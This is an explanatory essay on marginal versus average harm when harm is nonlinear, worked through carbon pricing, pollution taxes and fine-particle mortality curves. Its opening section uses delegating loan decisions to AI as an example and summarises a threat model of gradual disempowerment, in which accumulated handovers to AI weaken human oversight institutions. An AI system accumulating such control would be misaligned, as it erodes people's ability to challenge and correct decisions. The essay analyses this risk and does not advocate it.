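# Marginal and average harm when total harm is nonlinear, from carbon emissions to decisions delegated to AI

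## Total, average and marginal harm

Marginal harm is the extra harm done by one more unit of an activity, given how much of it there already is. Average harm is the total harm so far divided by the number of units. People easily confuse the two because they are equal when harm grows in proportion to its cause. Otherwise, they can differ widely. For example, if artificial intelligence (AI) systems already make a fifth of the decisions in some domain, such as which loan applications a country's banks approve, does delegating one more decision to them do the same harm as it would have done when they made none?

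If an AI system wrongly refuses one good applicant in fifty, and the error hurts only that applicant, then the millionth delegated decision carries the same expected harm as the first, and marginal harm equals average harm. But some writers on AI risk worry about a harm that comes from many decisions together rather than from any single one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what it calls accumulated delegation, in which people hand consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The preprint presents this as one way AI could eliminate humanity and does not claim that dependence on AI must lead to that outcome.

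Nobody has yet plotted that harm against the AI share, the fraction of decisions in a domain that AI systems make. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) listed finding the thresholds beyond which people critically lose influence among their research priorities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats that list and adds that the problem still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. Arithmetic can't supply the missing curve, but it can show how much the answer to the loan question depends on the curve's shape.

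### The ratio of marginal to average harm

If $x$ is the amount of an activity and $D(x)$ is the total harm it does, with $D(0)=0$, then average harm is $D(x)/x$ and marginal harm is $D'(x)$, the slope of the total-harm curve at $x$. When the activity comes in whole units, the exact harm of the next unit is $D(x+1)-D(x)$, which the slope closely approximates once $x$ is large. The baseline is the value of $x$ at which the slope is measured, which is the amount already under way, or expected, when the next unit is added.

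A third quantity ties these together. The elasticity of harm is the percentage rise in total harm when the activity grows by one per cent. In symbols it is the proportional change in $D$ divided by the proportional change in $x$:

$$\frac{dD/D}{dx/x}=\frac{x\,D'(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)/x}$$

The last expression is marginal harm divided by average harm, so the elasticity equals this ratio. Multiplying average harm by the elasticity therefore gives marginal harm. If one per cent more of an activity brings two per cent more harm, the next unit does twice the average harm.

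If $D(x)=kx^n$, the ratio of marginal to average harm (the elasticity) is $n$ at every baseline, because the slope is $nkx^{n-1}$ and the average is $kx^{n-1}$. The ratio is 2 for a quadratic, 1 for a straight line through the origin, and one half for a square root. On other curves the elasticity changes with $x$, so an estimate applies only at its own baseline.

If total harm is $D=x^2$, the first ten units do 100 units of harm, an average of 10 each. Eleven units do 121, so the eleventh adds 21, a little over twice the average of the first ten. (The slope at ten is exactly 20, and the eleventh unit adds 1 more than that because the curve keeps steepening between ten and eleven.) This curve is easier to compare with a straight line and a square root if all three are scaled so that the first ten units do a total harm of 100.

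| Total harm | Harm of the 1st unit | Average of the first ten | Harm of the 11th unit | Average of the first eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| $10x$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $31.6\sqrt{x}$ | 31.6 | 10 | 4.9 | 9.5 |

The rows have the same total harm after ten units, but the eleventh unit does more than four times as much harm in the top row as in the bottom one.

The last column illustrates a general rule: average harm rises exactly when marginal harm exceeds it. The reason is the same as for a student's average mark. A new mark above the current average pulls the average up, and a new mark below it pulls the average down. Differentiating $D(x)/x$ gives the same result:

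$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{D(x)}{x}\right)=\frac{1}{x}\left(D'(x)-\frac{D(x)}{x}\right)$$

The right-hand side is positive when marginal harm exceeds average harm. If nothing else changes, a record of average harm over time therefore gives some information about marginal harm. If the average harm per AI-made decision rises as the AI share grows, the latest decisions are doing more harm than the earlier ones did on average.

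### Four shapes

Harm is convex when each further unit does more harm than the one before. This is the usual assumption about pollution. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Correcting Externalities* describes the added damage as modest at low levels of pollution and growing as pollution rises. When total harm is convex and starts from zero, marginal harm is above average harm at every level.

When harm is concave, each unit of activity does less harm than the one before because there is less left to damage, so marginal harm is below average harm. A fixed initial harm also puts the marginal below the average, even when all later harm is proportional to the activity. If starting an activity does 50 units of harm and each unit of activity adds 5, the average after ten units is 10, while the next unit adds only 5.

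An S-shaped curve is convex at first and concave later. It is the shape most likely to mislead, because marginal and average harm peak at different places. Consider an invented example in which $x$ runs from 0 to 100 and

$$D(x)=\frac{100x^2}{x^2+2500}$$

| $x$ | Total harm | Average harm | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 25 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
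| 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Marginal harm peaks at about 29, where the total harm curve is steepest. Average harm keeps rising until 50, where it equals marginal harm. Between those two points, each unit does less harm than the one before, but someone watching the average would think that further units were becoming worse. In the bottom row, at 80, the next unit does less harm than the next unit at 10, even though total harm is almost nineteen times as high. Low marginal harm can therefore mean either that the activity is mild or that most of the damage has already happened.

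In the fourth shape, harm stays flat or nearly flat until the activity reaches a threshold, then jumps. Suppose that fewer than 30 units of activity do no harm and that reaching 30 causes 100 units of harm at once. Marginal harm is zero at both 20 and 40 units of activity, but average harm at 40 is 2.5. The curve's slope is undefined at the threshold, so the elasticity identity fails there. Someone who doesn't know where the threshold lies has to consider the chance that the next act crosses it. Some systems with thresholds also show hysteresis, meaning that undoing the jump takes a larger reduction in activity than the increase that caused it.

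With a fifth of decisions already delegated, delegating one more would do more harm than the first did if the total harm curve is convex, less if it is concave, and the same if it is a straight line. If the curve is S-shaped or has a jump, any of these results is possible, depending on where a fifth falls along it.

### Why economists price at the margin

A per-act price is a charge, or a weight in someone's deliberation, that reflects the harm a single act adds. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon, which prices one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists set such prices at marginal harm, using reasoning that goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou observed that an investor looks at what the next increment of resources will yield to himself. Its yield to society can be smaller, because part of the effect falls on people whom nobody compensates. For example,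 factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and damages their buildings, and cars wear out the surface of the road. The investor will therefore carry such activities too far. Pigou proposed taxing them and paying a bounty for activities whose uncounted effects are good.

The margin matters because moving the last unit of resources from one use to another raises the total yield to society if that unit would yield more in the new use. No such gain remains only when marginal yields are equal across uses. *The Economics of Welfare* states this result on the assumptions that there are no costs of movement and that only one arrangement makes the marginal yields equal. The second assumption fails for some harm curves.

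Charging people the average harm can lead them to the wrong decision. If ten acts are already happening, harm is $x^2$, and someone would gain 12 from an eleventh, she will go ahead when charged the average harm of 10. Her act adds 21 units of harm, so society is 9 worse off. On the square-root curve, the same charge of 10 deters someone who would gain 7, although her act would have added only 4.9 units of harm.

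When harm depends on the total, everyone's acts count towards the baseline. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, consider many firms in one city that discharge sulphur dioxide. If each firm is small, each should pay essentially a flat rate equal to marginal harm at the total level of discharge, regardless of its own history. By the same reasoning, if AI systems already make a fifth of a country's loan decisions, the baseline for a bank's first delegated decision is a fifth.

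In practice, no firm knows the total when it acts. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict it after a modest number of periods, much as they predict next week's input prices. Alternatively, the state can announce a rate, observe the resulting total, and adjust. Uncertainty about the harm curve does not justify a price of zero. In their analysis, the tax schedule should then follow expected harm, averaged over the possible curves, provided that uncertainty about harm is unrelated to uncertainty about what it costs firms to cut back.

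LibreTexts' *Pigouvian Taxes* defines the tax as the marginal externality (the uncompensated harm to others) at the socially efficient quantity, which may differ from today's quantity. In an example from Baumol and Oates (1971), *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, each unit of a factory's output now does 50 cents' worth of smoke damage, but would do only 20 cents' worth once the factory had installed the right equipment and made the other worthwhile adjustments. The correct tax is 20 cents. A tax of 50 cents would cut output too far, even though one more unit does 50 cents' worth of damage today. Similarly, the harm from delegating one more decision to AI, at the present share of decisions delegated, may differ from the charge that would lead society to the best share.

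Baumol and Oates doubted that anyone could compute either number for most activities. They proposed choosing an acceptable standard, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raising the charge until emissions fell enough to meet it. They admitted that the standard would be somewhat arbitrary. They would use this method only where there was clear reason to think that existing harm was high and that feasible cuts would reduce it a good deal, which is hard to show for an activity whose harm curve is unknown.

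### Charging every unit the final price

Charging every unit the marginal harm generally does not collect an amount equal to the total harm. A charge of $D'(x)$ on each of $x$ units collects $xD'(x)$, and dividing this by total harm gives $xD'(x)/D(x)$, which is again the elasticity. If harm is proportional to $x^2$, the charge collects twice the harm. With $D(x) = x^2$, for example, ten units are charged 20 each, which collects 200 when the harm is 100. If harm is proportional to $\sqrt{x}$, the charge collects half the harm. The two amounts are equal at every quantity only if harm is proportional to $x$.

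Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, argued that a flat emissions tax can distort which firms stay in business. Suppose there is a single polluter, and the tax rate equals the marginal damage of the last unit emitted. If marginal damage rises with emissions, the firm pays more in tax than its emissions cost society, and it may close even though its output is worth more than all its costs, including pollution. If marginal damage falls, the firm pays too little, and firms that do more harm than good can survive.

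Their solution was a series of numbered permits, each with a rental fee equal to the damage its emissions would do if all lower-numbered permits were already in use. For $D=x^2$, the first ten fees are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and they add up to 100, the total harm from ten units. Firms may trade the permits. When ten are in use, the permit with a fee of 1 sells for 18 and the permit with a fee of 19 sells for nothing, so using any of them costs 19. Every firm therefore faces the full marginal harm when it decides on one more unit, but the authority collects only the total harm.

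Whether the excess needs correcting depends on the size of the actors. In *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, Spulber (1985) modelled an industry that small firms can freely enter and leave, and found that a tax at marginal damage leads to the right number of firms. He read the surplus as a rent on a scarce resource. A landowner likewise collects more than it costs to provide the land, but this doesn't mean that land is overpriced. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Spulber agreed with Collinge and Oates about large entrants. When one firm's arrival changes marginal damage appreciably, the firm should pay the area under the marginal damage curve over the emissions it adds. Spulber's result for small firms is the relevant one for a single delegated decision, which is about as small as an entrant can be.

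### One act and a large block

The area under the marginal curve is also the right measure for any large block of acts. Adding $h$ units to a baseline of $x$ does harm of $D(x+h)-D(x)$. Multiplying the marginal harm at $x$ by $h$ gives $hD'(x)$, which treats the slope as constant across the block. For $D=x^2$, this underestimates the harm by exactly $h^2$. With a baseline of 10, adding one unit does harm of 21, and the multiplication gives 20. Adding ten units does harm of 300, and the multiplication gives 200. Using the slope at the far end of the block instead gives 400, which is too high.

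When the total harm curve is concave, multiplying the marginal harm at the baseline by the number of added acts overstates the harm they do together. When the added acts cross a threshold, this calculation can miss all of their harm. In the earlier example, where harm jumps at 30, one more act at a baseline of 20 does no harm, so multiplication gives zero for twenty more acts, even though they would do 100 units of harm.

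Whether a choice concerns a single act or a block of acts depends on how much it covers. A loan officer who passes one file to an AI system is choosing a single act. A ministry that moves all its benefit claims to such a system is choosing a block, even if each claim is small, so it needs the difference between total harm with the move and total harm without it.

Marginal prices can even keep a society at a bad level of activity. If every act on the S-shaped curve brings a benefit of 0.7, a correct per-act price at 80 acts lets the next one go ahead, because it does only 0.50 units of harm. The same is true of every later act up to 100, where total benefits are 70 and total harm is 80. Stopping at about nine acts would have left a net gain of roughly 3, but each step from 80 to 100 is an improvement, and no price on the next act would show that going back to nine is better still. Kaplow and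 Shavell note in passing that when harm is not convex, adjusting step by step may lead to a point that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away.

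## What the next tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The social cost of carbon is the marginal harm of carbon dioxide, measured in money per tonne. The OECD's *The social cost of carbon* defines it as the present value of the damage from one more tonne entering the atmosphere. Present value is what future losses are worth today, with later losses counting for less. Economists quote the cost per tonne of either carbon dioxide or carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide equals about $367 per tonne of carbon.

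### From an emission to a price

Economists estimate the cost in four steps. First, they project future emissions, population and income. Second, they use a climate model to estimate how much those emissions will warm the planet. Third, they use a damage function, which relates warming to losses, to calculate the harm in each year, usually as a share of world output. Finally, they discount each year's harm to the present and add up the results. An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links these steps.

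To find the harm of added emissions, modellers simulate the same future twice, with a little extra carbon dioxide in one run, and compare the damage. A comparison of three models in the National Academies' *Damages Module* (2017) adds a pulse of 3.7 billion tonnes in 2020. Dividing the extra damage by the tonnes added gives the harm per tonne. This is close to the marginal harm because the pulse is small beside the trillions of tonnes people have already emitted.

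### The harm in a single year

DICE is the most widely used of these models. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its 2023 version, in which yearly damage grows with the square of warming. Damage as a share of world output is $0.003467\,T^2$, where $T$ is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. (The coefficient appears in the paper's working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023.) Damage is therefore 3.1 per cent of output at 3 °C and 7.0 per cent at 4.5 °C.

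Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year and that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 °C. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example. One more tonne then adds $0.45\times10^{-12}$ degrees, and multiplying this by the slope of the damage function and by output gives the extra damage in dollars per year:

$$10^{14}\times(2\times0.003467\,T)\times(0.45\times10^{-12})\approx0.312\,T$$

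| Warming | Carbon dioxide emitted so far | Total damage per year | Average damage per tonne per year | Marginal damage per tonne per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 3,333 billion tonnes | $0.78 trillion | $0.23 | $0.47 |
| 3 °C | 6,667 billion tonnes | $3.12 trillion | $0.47 | $0.94 |

Marginal damage is twice the average in both rows, as it is on any curve of the form $kx^2$. The average damage per tonne at 3 °C is 47 cents, the same as the marginal damage of a tonne emitted at 1.5 °C.

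The factor of two depends on the square in the damage function, and the choice of a square is partly a judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus summed three parts to get the 3.1 per cent at 3 °C. A survey of published studies gave 1.6 per cent, and a study of climate tipping points (abrupt shifts such as the collapse of an ice sheet) added 1 per cent. They added 0.5 per cent on their own judgement for effects that the studies leave out. They assumed that each part grows with the square of warming. They fitted the function to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and warn that it does not suit higher temperatures. The function also does not depend on how fast the warming happens.

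### Pricing a tonne over its lifetime

The 47 cents is the harm in one year only. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and leaves it slowly, so the same tonne does harm again next year and for a long time afterwards. How much harm it does in 2080 depends on how warm the world is in 2080. OECD gives the full price in a simplified form of a model by Hoel and Kverndokk, which in a version without an end date is

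$$\text{SCC}_t=\int_t^{\infty}D'(S_\tau)\,e^{-(r+f)(\tau-t)}\,d\tau$$

Here $S_\tau$ is the stock of carbon dioxide in the air at time $\tau$, $D'(S_\tau)$ is the marginal damage per year at that stock, $r$ is the discount rate and $f$ is the rate at which the stock decays. Discounting lowers the value of later damage, and decay reduces how much of that damage occurs. The formula holds whether or not the world's emissions follow a sensible path.

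The baseline for a pollutant that disperses quickly, such as nitrogen oxides at street level, is today's pollution, while for carbon dioxide it is the whole future path of the stock. If the stock never changed, the integral would reduce to $D'(S)/(r+f)$. With marginal damage $D'(S)$ of 47 cents a year, a discount rate $r$ of 2 per cent and no decay ($f=0$), the price would be about $23.

Suppose instead that warming rises steadily from 1.5 °C to 3 °C over the next century and then stops. The price of a tonne emitted today becomes about $34, even though today's climate is the same as before. If output also grows by 1 per cent a year while the discount rate stays at 2 per cent, the price is about $76, because damage in DICE is a share of output, so a richer world loses more. The same reasoning applies to any act with lasting effects, including delegating a decision to AI when that is hard to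 reverse.

The price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on the harm it will do for as long as it stays in the atmosphere, so the price can start falling while the stock is still rising. In Hoel and Kverndokk's model, the best carbon tax rises and then falls, peaking before the stock does. A tonne emitted shortly before the stock peaks will spend most of its time in the atmosphere when the stock is lower.

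The discount rate has a very large effect on these sums. In DICE-2023, the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 is $32 at a constant rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent and $485 at 1 per cent. Economists often build the rate from the formula

$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

where $\rho$ is the discount on people's wellbeing merely because they live later, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows, a dollar lost in the future matters less than a dollar lost now. If it shrinks, a future dollar may matter more. The discount rate therefore also depends on the future path, and severe enough climate damage can lower it.

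### How much the assumed curve matters

Suppose that three damage curves all pass through DICE's 3.12 per cent of output at 3 °C, but one is a straight line, one is quadratic and one is quartic (it grows with the fourth power of warming). With the other assumptions of the one-year example unchanged, marginal damage per tonne per year is:

| Damage curve | At 1.5 °C | At 3 °C | At 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
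| Linear | $0.47 | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| Quadratic | $0.47 | $0.94 | $1.25 |
| Quartic | $0.23 | $1.87 | $4.44 |

The quartic curve gives the lowest price at 1.5 °C, but at 4 °C its price is more than nine times that of the straight line. Even an accurate estimate of total damage at 3 °C would not be enough to determine which row to use.

*As Bad as it Gets* (Bretschger and Pattakou, 2018) compares damage functions from linear to quartic in a model economy where accumulated emissions destroy capital and so slow growth. After 14 years, the social cost of carbon relative to output was more than ten times as high with the quartic function as with the linear one.

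That ratio partly reflects different starting costs. Bretschger and Pattakou set the starting cost at $20 per tonne of carbon for the linear function and $120 for the quartic, taking both from the range in earlier studies, so the gap was already sixfold in the first year. When they gave every function the same starting cost, the linear and quadratic functions produced almost identical paths, but the quartic path still differed substantially. This second comparison is a fairer test of curvature, and it suggests that mild convexity may have little effect on the price and strong convexity a large effect, at least in their model.

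There is little evidence about the exponent. According to Bretschger and Pattakou, the best-known models lack a strong empirical basis for their damage functions. They cite Ackerman and Stanton's calculation that, under one of Nordhaus's earlier functions, the world would lose half its output only at 19 °C of warming. Martin Weitzman thought this implausible and added a term that grows with roughly the seventh power of temperature, which lowers that threshold to 6 °C, but nobody has observed an economy at either level of warming.

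When the exponent is uncertain, the price should follow expected harm, as Kaplow and Shavell argued for pollution taxes in general, rather than the harm implied by the flattest curve. If the quartic curve in the table has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the straight line has a 90 per cent chance, expected marginal damage at 4 °C is about 87 cents, nearly twice the straight-line figure.

Models also differ in the height of the damage curve. The National Academies compared DICE with two other models, FUND and PAGE, using the same future climate and economy for all three. Damage in 2100 was four times as high in DICE and PAGE as in FUND. In FUND, farming gains from modest warming, and coastal defences remove much of the risk from rising seas. PAGE includes a chance of an abrupt, unspecified loss once warming passes 3 °C. The models also differed in when an extra pulse of emissions had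 its effect, and even in whether that effect was a harm or a benefit. Barrage and Nordhaus tested a higher curve within DICE, keeping the quadratic shape but raising damage at 3 °C to 9 per cent of output. The cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 was then $124, compared with $50 to $66 for the standard curve, depending on the future path.

### How much the future path matters

DICE-2023 gives different costs for the same tonne of carbon dioxide on different paths. The figures below are in 2019 dollars per tonne, by year of emission.

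| Future path in Barrage and Nordhaus | 2020 | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | $66 | $78 | $175 |
| Countries meet and extend their Paris pledges | $61 | $72 | $159 |
| Policy that maximises welfare in the model | $50 | $59 | $125 |

Warming in 2100 is 3.6 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C under the welfare-maximising policy. A tonne emitted in 2020 costs about a third more on the hotter path. The year of emission has a larger effect. On every path, a tonne emitted in 2050 costs at least two and a half times as much as one emitted in 2020, partly because the world is warmer and richer by then.

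As with Baumol and Oates's smoky factory, the right tax in DICE is lower than the harm one more unit does today. A tonne emitted in 2020 does $66 of harm if current policies continue, but the tax on the best path is $50. An official estimating the harm from a new airport's emissions under current policies should use $66 a tonne.

A strict temperature limit is an exception to this pattern. When Barrage and Nordhaus required warming to stay below 2 °C, the cost of the next tonne in 2020 was $75, higher than under current policies, even though the world was cooler. They explain that a firm limit works like a damage curve with a sharp kink at 2 °C. Under such a limit, emitting one more tonne forces someone to make an expensive cut elsewhere.

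The emissions path can matter far more than this. *The social cost of carbon emissions* (Foley, Rezai and Taylor, 2013) uses a model in which unchecked emissions eventually destroy about 30 per cent of potential output. On the best path, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted now costs about $55 ($200 per tonne of carbon). If people go on emitting without any price on carbon, it costs about $410 ($1,500 per tonne of carbon), roughly seven times as much. The cost is higher because the added tonne warms an already hotter world, where damage rises more steeply, and because consumption per person eventually shrinks, which pulls the discount rate below 1 per cent and gives distant losses more weight. Cutting a tonne on the unchecked path would cost only about $44, far less than the harm it would prevent.

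Foley and colleagues conclude that a social cost of carbon has meaning only for a stated path. The size of their gap depends on the catastrophe in their unchecked path. DICE, which has no such collapse, gives a much smaller gap in the same direction.

The cost of a tonne depends partly on future population, output and emissions, which are uncertain. In *The Role of Scenario Uncertainty in Estimating the Benefits of Carbon Mitigation*, Marten (2014) ran FUND with 400 scenarios for these and compared the average cost with the cost under a single central scenario. Including the uncertainty raised the cost by 25 to 30 per cent when $\eta$ was 1.5, in one case from $22 to $28 for a tonne emitted in 2015. The increase was 5 to 10 per cent when $\eta$ was 1, and there was none with a constant discount rate.

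According to Marten, the uncertainty acts mainly through income. In scenarios where incomes grow slowly, the discount rate is low, so future damage counts heavily. These scenarios raise the average by more than fast-growth scenarios lower it. A constant discount rate removes this effect.

The level of emissions still affects the price, despite the last result. If total damage is quadratic, marginal damage is linear, so scenarios with high and low emissions offset each other in the average. Spreading the scenarios around the same centre therefore does not change the average price, but moving the centre would. Marten also added the possibility that countries other than the United States would adopt climate policies. This barely changed the price, but it barely changed emissions either, because the experts he relied on thought such policies unlikely if the United States took no further action.

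Much of the cost arises far in the future. When Marten included all the main uncertainties, damage after 2100 accounted for between 50 and 85 per cent of his average estimate, depending on how he discounted the future.

### When two curvatures cancel

In a 2014 model by Golosov and colleagues, the cost of a tonne relative to world output hardly depends on how much carbon dioxide is already in the air. This seems to contradict the argument so far, but the model still treats damage as convex in warming. It also has warming rise with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling of the concentration adds the same number of degrees. Each further tonne in the air therefore warms the planet less than the one before, which largely offsets the greater damage from each further degree.

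DICE's own numbers show how close the two effects can come to cancelling. In DICE-2023, a doubling of the concentration eventually brings 3 °C of warming. If $x$ is the concentration relative to its level before industrialisation, long-run warming is $3\log_2 x$. With quadratic damage, the harm from a little more carbon dioxide in the air is then proportional to

$$\frac{\ln x}{x}$$

Marginal damage rises by 28 per cent as $x$ goes from 1.5 to 2. As $x$ goes from 2 to 4, marginal damage stays within about 6 per cent of its value at $x = 2$, even though warming rises from 3 °C to 6 °C. If warming increased linearly with $x$, marginal damage would double between those two temperatures.

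Golosov and colleagues used an exponential damage function, which makes the cancelling exact relative to output. Suppose that the share of output that survives climate damage is $e^{-\gamma S}$, where $S$ is the stock of carbon dioxide above its natural level and $\gamma$ is a constant. Differentiating shows that one more tonne always removes the same fraction, $\gamma$, of whatever output is left. The loss in each future year then grows in step with output. If $\eta$ is 1, population is constant and people consume a fixed share of output, the discount rate is $\rho+g$, and the growth in losses cancels the $g$. With a steady rate of decay $f$, the price comes to

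$$\text{SCC}_t=\frac{\gamma}{\rho+f}\,Y_t$$

where $Y_t$ is output today. The future path has dropped out of the formula. A government could set this price without forecasting emissions at all, and would only have to raise it as the economy grew.

The result requires three conditions to hold at once. Damage must steepen with warming about as fast as the logarithmic relation between concentration and warming flattens. The discount rate must rise one for one with growth. Each tonne emitted must also add the same amount to the concentration, however much people have already emitted.

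The last condition is the weakest. Oceans and forests absorb part of each year's emissions, but that share shrinks as the total grows. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remained in the air after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. A later tonne therefore leaves more carbon dioxide in the air than an earlier one, which offsets the weaker warming effect of each tonne that stays there. Bretschger and Pattakou argue that economists should give up the idea that the curvatures cancel, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded that warming is almost proportional to cumulative emissions.

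That objection looks right for the range of warming in current policy debates. If warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, as in the one-year example, nothing offsets the convexity of damage, so each further tonne costs more than the last. The 2023 version of DICE has a new carbon cycle for this reason, though Barrage and Nordhaus caution that few others have used it and that it fits very large pulses poorly. Golosov and colleagues' flat price could still be roughly correct for a different reason, which is that damage may be close to proportional to warming. In that case, the cost relative to output is constant in Bretschger and Pattakou's model as well.

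### Published estimates and official values

*Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2024) holds 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their mean is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most common values are $50 to $75 per tonne of carbon ($14 to $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide), but a long tail of high estimates raises the mean. Only 1.1 per cent of the estimates show a benefit from emissions. The newly added papers average $629 per tonne of carbon (about $172 per tonne of carbon dioxide), compared with $400 per tonne of carbon for those already in the database.

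The mean is a poor guide to what a tonne costs on any particular path, because it mixes estimates based on different futures, damage curves and discount rates. Foley and colleagues criticised a US government working group for similarly averaging the results of three models in 2010. They also objected to its fixed discount rates, which could not fall on paths where climate damage slowed growth.

Governments use the social cost of carbon mainly to weigh regulations and public projects, and many have their own way of estimating it, according to the OECD. Official values have sometimes lagged behind research. In 2022, when the US government's value was $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, by Rennert and colleagues, gave a preferred estimate of $185 at a discount rate of 2 per cent, with a range from $44 to $413.

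## Air pollution that levels off and lakes that tip

Damage from carbon dioxide probably steepens as the planet warms, so later tonnes do more damage than earlier ones. A small increase in fine particles, by contrast, seems to cause more deaths in clean air than in dirty air. Shallow lakes can stay clear for years while phosphorus builds up, then turn turbid quite suddenly. In both a dirty city and a turbid lake, a small cut in pollution may achieve almost nothing, even though a large one would achieve a great deal.

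### Deaths from fine particles

Fine particles are specks less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, mostly from burning fuel. Scientists measure them in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The main long-running studies cover average outdoor concentrations of about 5 to 30 µg/m³, a narrow range for working out how harm changes with concentration.

Pope, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality Associated with Ambient Air Pollution*, widened the range of exposures by including smokers, who inhale far more particles. They used records of 794,784 American adults over about six years. To put smoking and outdoor air on one scale, they assumed that a cigarette delivers 12 milligrams of particles and that an adult breathes 18 cubic metres of air a day. The table gives relative risks, so 2 means twice the death rate of the comparison group.

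| Exposure | Particles inhaled per day | Relative risk of cardiovascular death | Relative risk of lung cancer death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µg/m³ more in outdoor air | 0.18 mg | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Up to 3 cigarettes a day | 18 mg | 1.58 | 10.44 |
| 18 to 22 cigarettes a day | 240 mg | 2.42 | 19.88 |
| 43 or more cigarettes a day | 540 mg | 2.17 | 39.16 |

The top row compares people in dirtier and cleaner places, and the others compare smokers with people who never smoked. Per milligram, the added risk of cardiovascular death is more than 100 times as high in the top row as for someone smoking about 20 cigarettes a day.

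Pope and colleagues fitted a power curve for each disease. If $d$ is the daily dose in milligrams, the excess risk is $0.2685\,d^{0.273}$ for cardiovascular death and $0.3195\,d^{0.743}$ for lung cancer. The exponent of a power curve is its elasticity, which here is the ratio of marginal to average risk, so the marginal risk is 27 per cent of the average for cardiovascular death and 74 per cent for lung cancer. Doubling the dose raises the excess cardiovascular risk by about 21 per cent and the excess lung cancer risk by about 67 per cent. The overall death rate therefore flattens less than the cardiovascular death rate, especially in very dirty air, where lung cancer accounts for a larger share of the harm.

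These data include no doses between 0.9 milligrams a day, the highest from second-hand smoke, and 18 milligrams, the lowest from smoking. Pope and colleagues chose a power curve partly because it is simple and passes through zero, and that choice determines the curve's shape between those doses. The comparison is good evidence that cardiovascular risk flattens somewhere between city air and heavy smoking, but weaker evidence about how much the curve bends within the range of outdoor air.

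In 2018, Richard Burnett and colleagues published a model that addresses the outdoor range more directly. It draws on 41 cohort studies (studies that follow groups of people over time) of outdoor air in 16 countries, according to *Air quality and health co-benefits of China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking*. Its curve is steeper at low concentrations than earlier curves. The model attributes 8.9 million deaths a year to outdoor fine particles, compared with 4.2 million and 2.9 million in two editions of the Global Burden of Disease study. *The role of burden of disease assessment in tracking progress* explains that only part of the increase comes from the curve's shape, because Burnett's model also counts more causes of death.

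Newer studies also find steep curves at low exposure. *Carbonaceous Components Underlying Wildfire Smoke PM2.5-Associated Mortality in Older U.S. Adults* (2026) links each extra 1 µg/m³ of wildfire smoke particles to a 3.2 per cent higher death rate, compared with 0.9 per cent for other fine particles. The smoke curve rises steeply below about 0.5 µg/m³. But people who breathe a little smoke also breathe other particles, so this doesn't show that the curve for all particles is steepest in the cleanest air. *Short-term associations between ambient air pollution and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2026), which covers 11 years in the Chinese city of Nanning, finds that cardiovascular risk rises sharply at first and more slowly above about 50 µg/m³. The curve for decades of exposure may differ from this short-term one.

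### The dispute over clean air

*Blue Skies Bluer?* (Marshall, Apte and colleagues) points out that analysts of American air pollution usually assume a nearly straight curve relating concentration to deaths. The disagreement is mainly about the curve's shape at low concentrations. *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution* (Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall, 2014) describes two curves that Krewski and colleagues fitted to the same American data in 2009. On the nearly straight curve, any increase of 10 µg/m³ raises the death rate by 6.0 per cent. On the flattening curve, going from 10 to 20 µg/m³ raises it by 5.9 per cent, but going from 5 to 15 raises it by 9.5 per cent. The flattening curve predicted differences in survival between cities slightly better.

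The two curves nearly agree where most of the data lie. The table shows how much they differ elsewhere, using an invented city of a million people where 8,000 die each year when the air contains 10 µg/m³. It gives the yearly deaths that a cut of 1 µg/m³ would prevent from different starting points. The last two rows are only illustrations because they extend both curves well beyond American concentrations.

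| Starting concentration | Lives saved, flattening curve | Lives saved, nearly straight curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µg/m³ | 138 | 45 |
| 10 µg/m³ | 69 | 46 |
| 20 µg/m³ | 36 | 49 |
| 50 µg/m³ | 15 | 59 |
| 100 µg/m³ | 8 | 79 |

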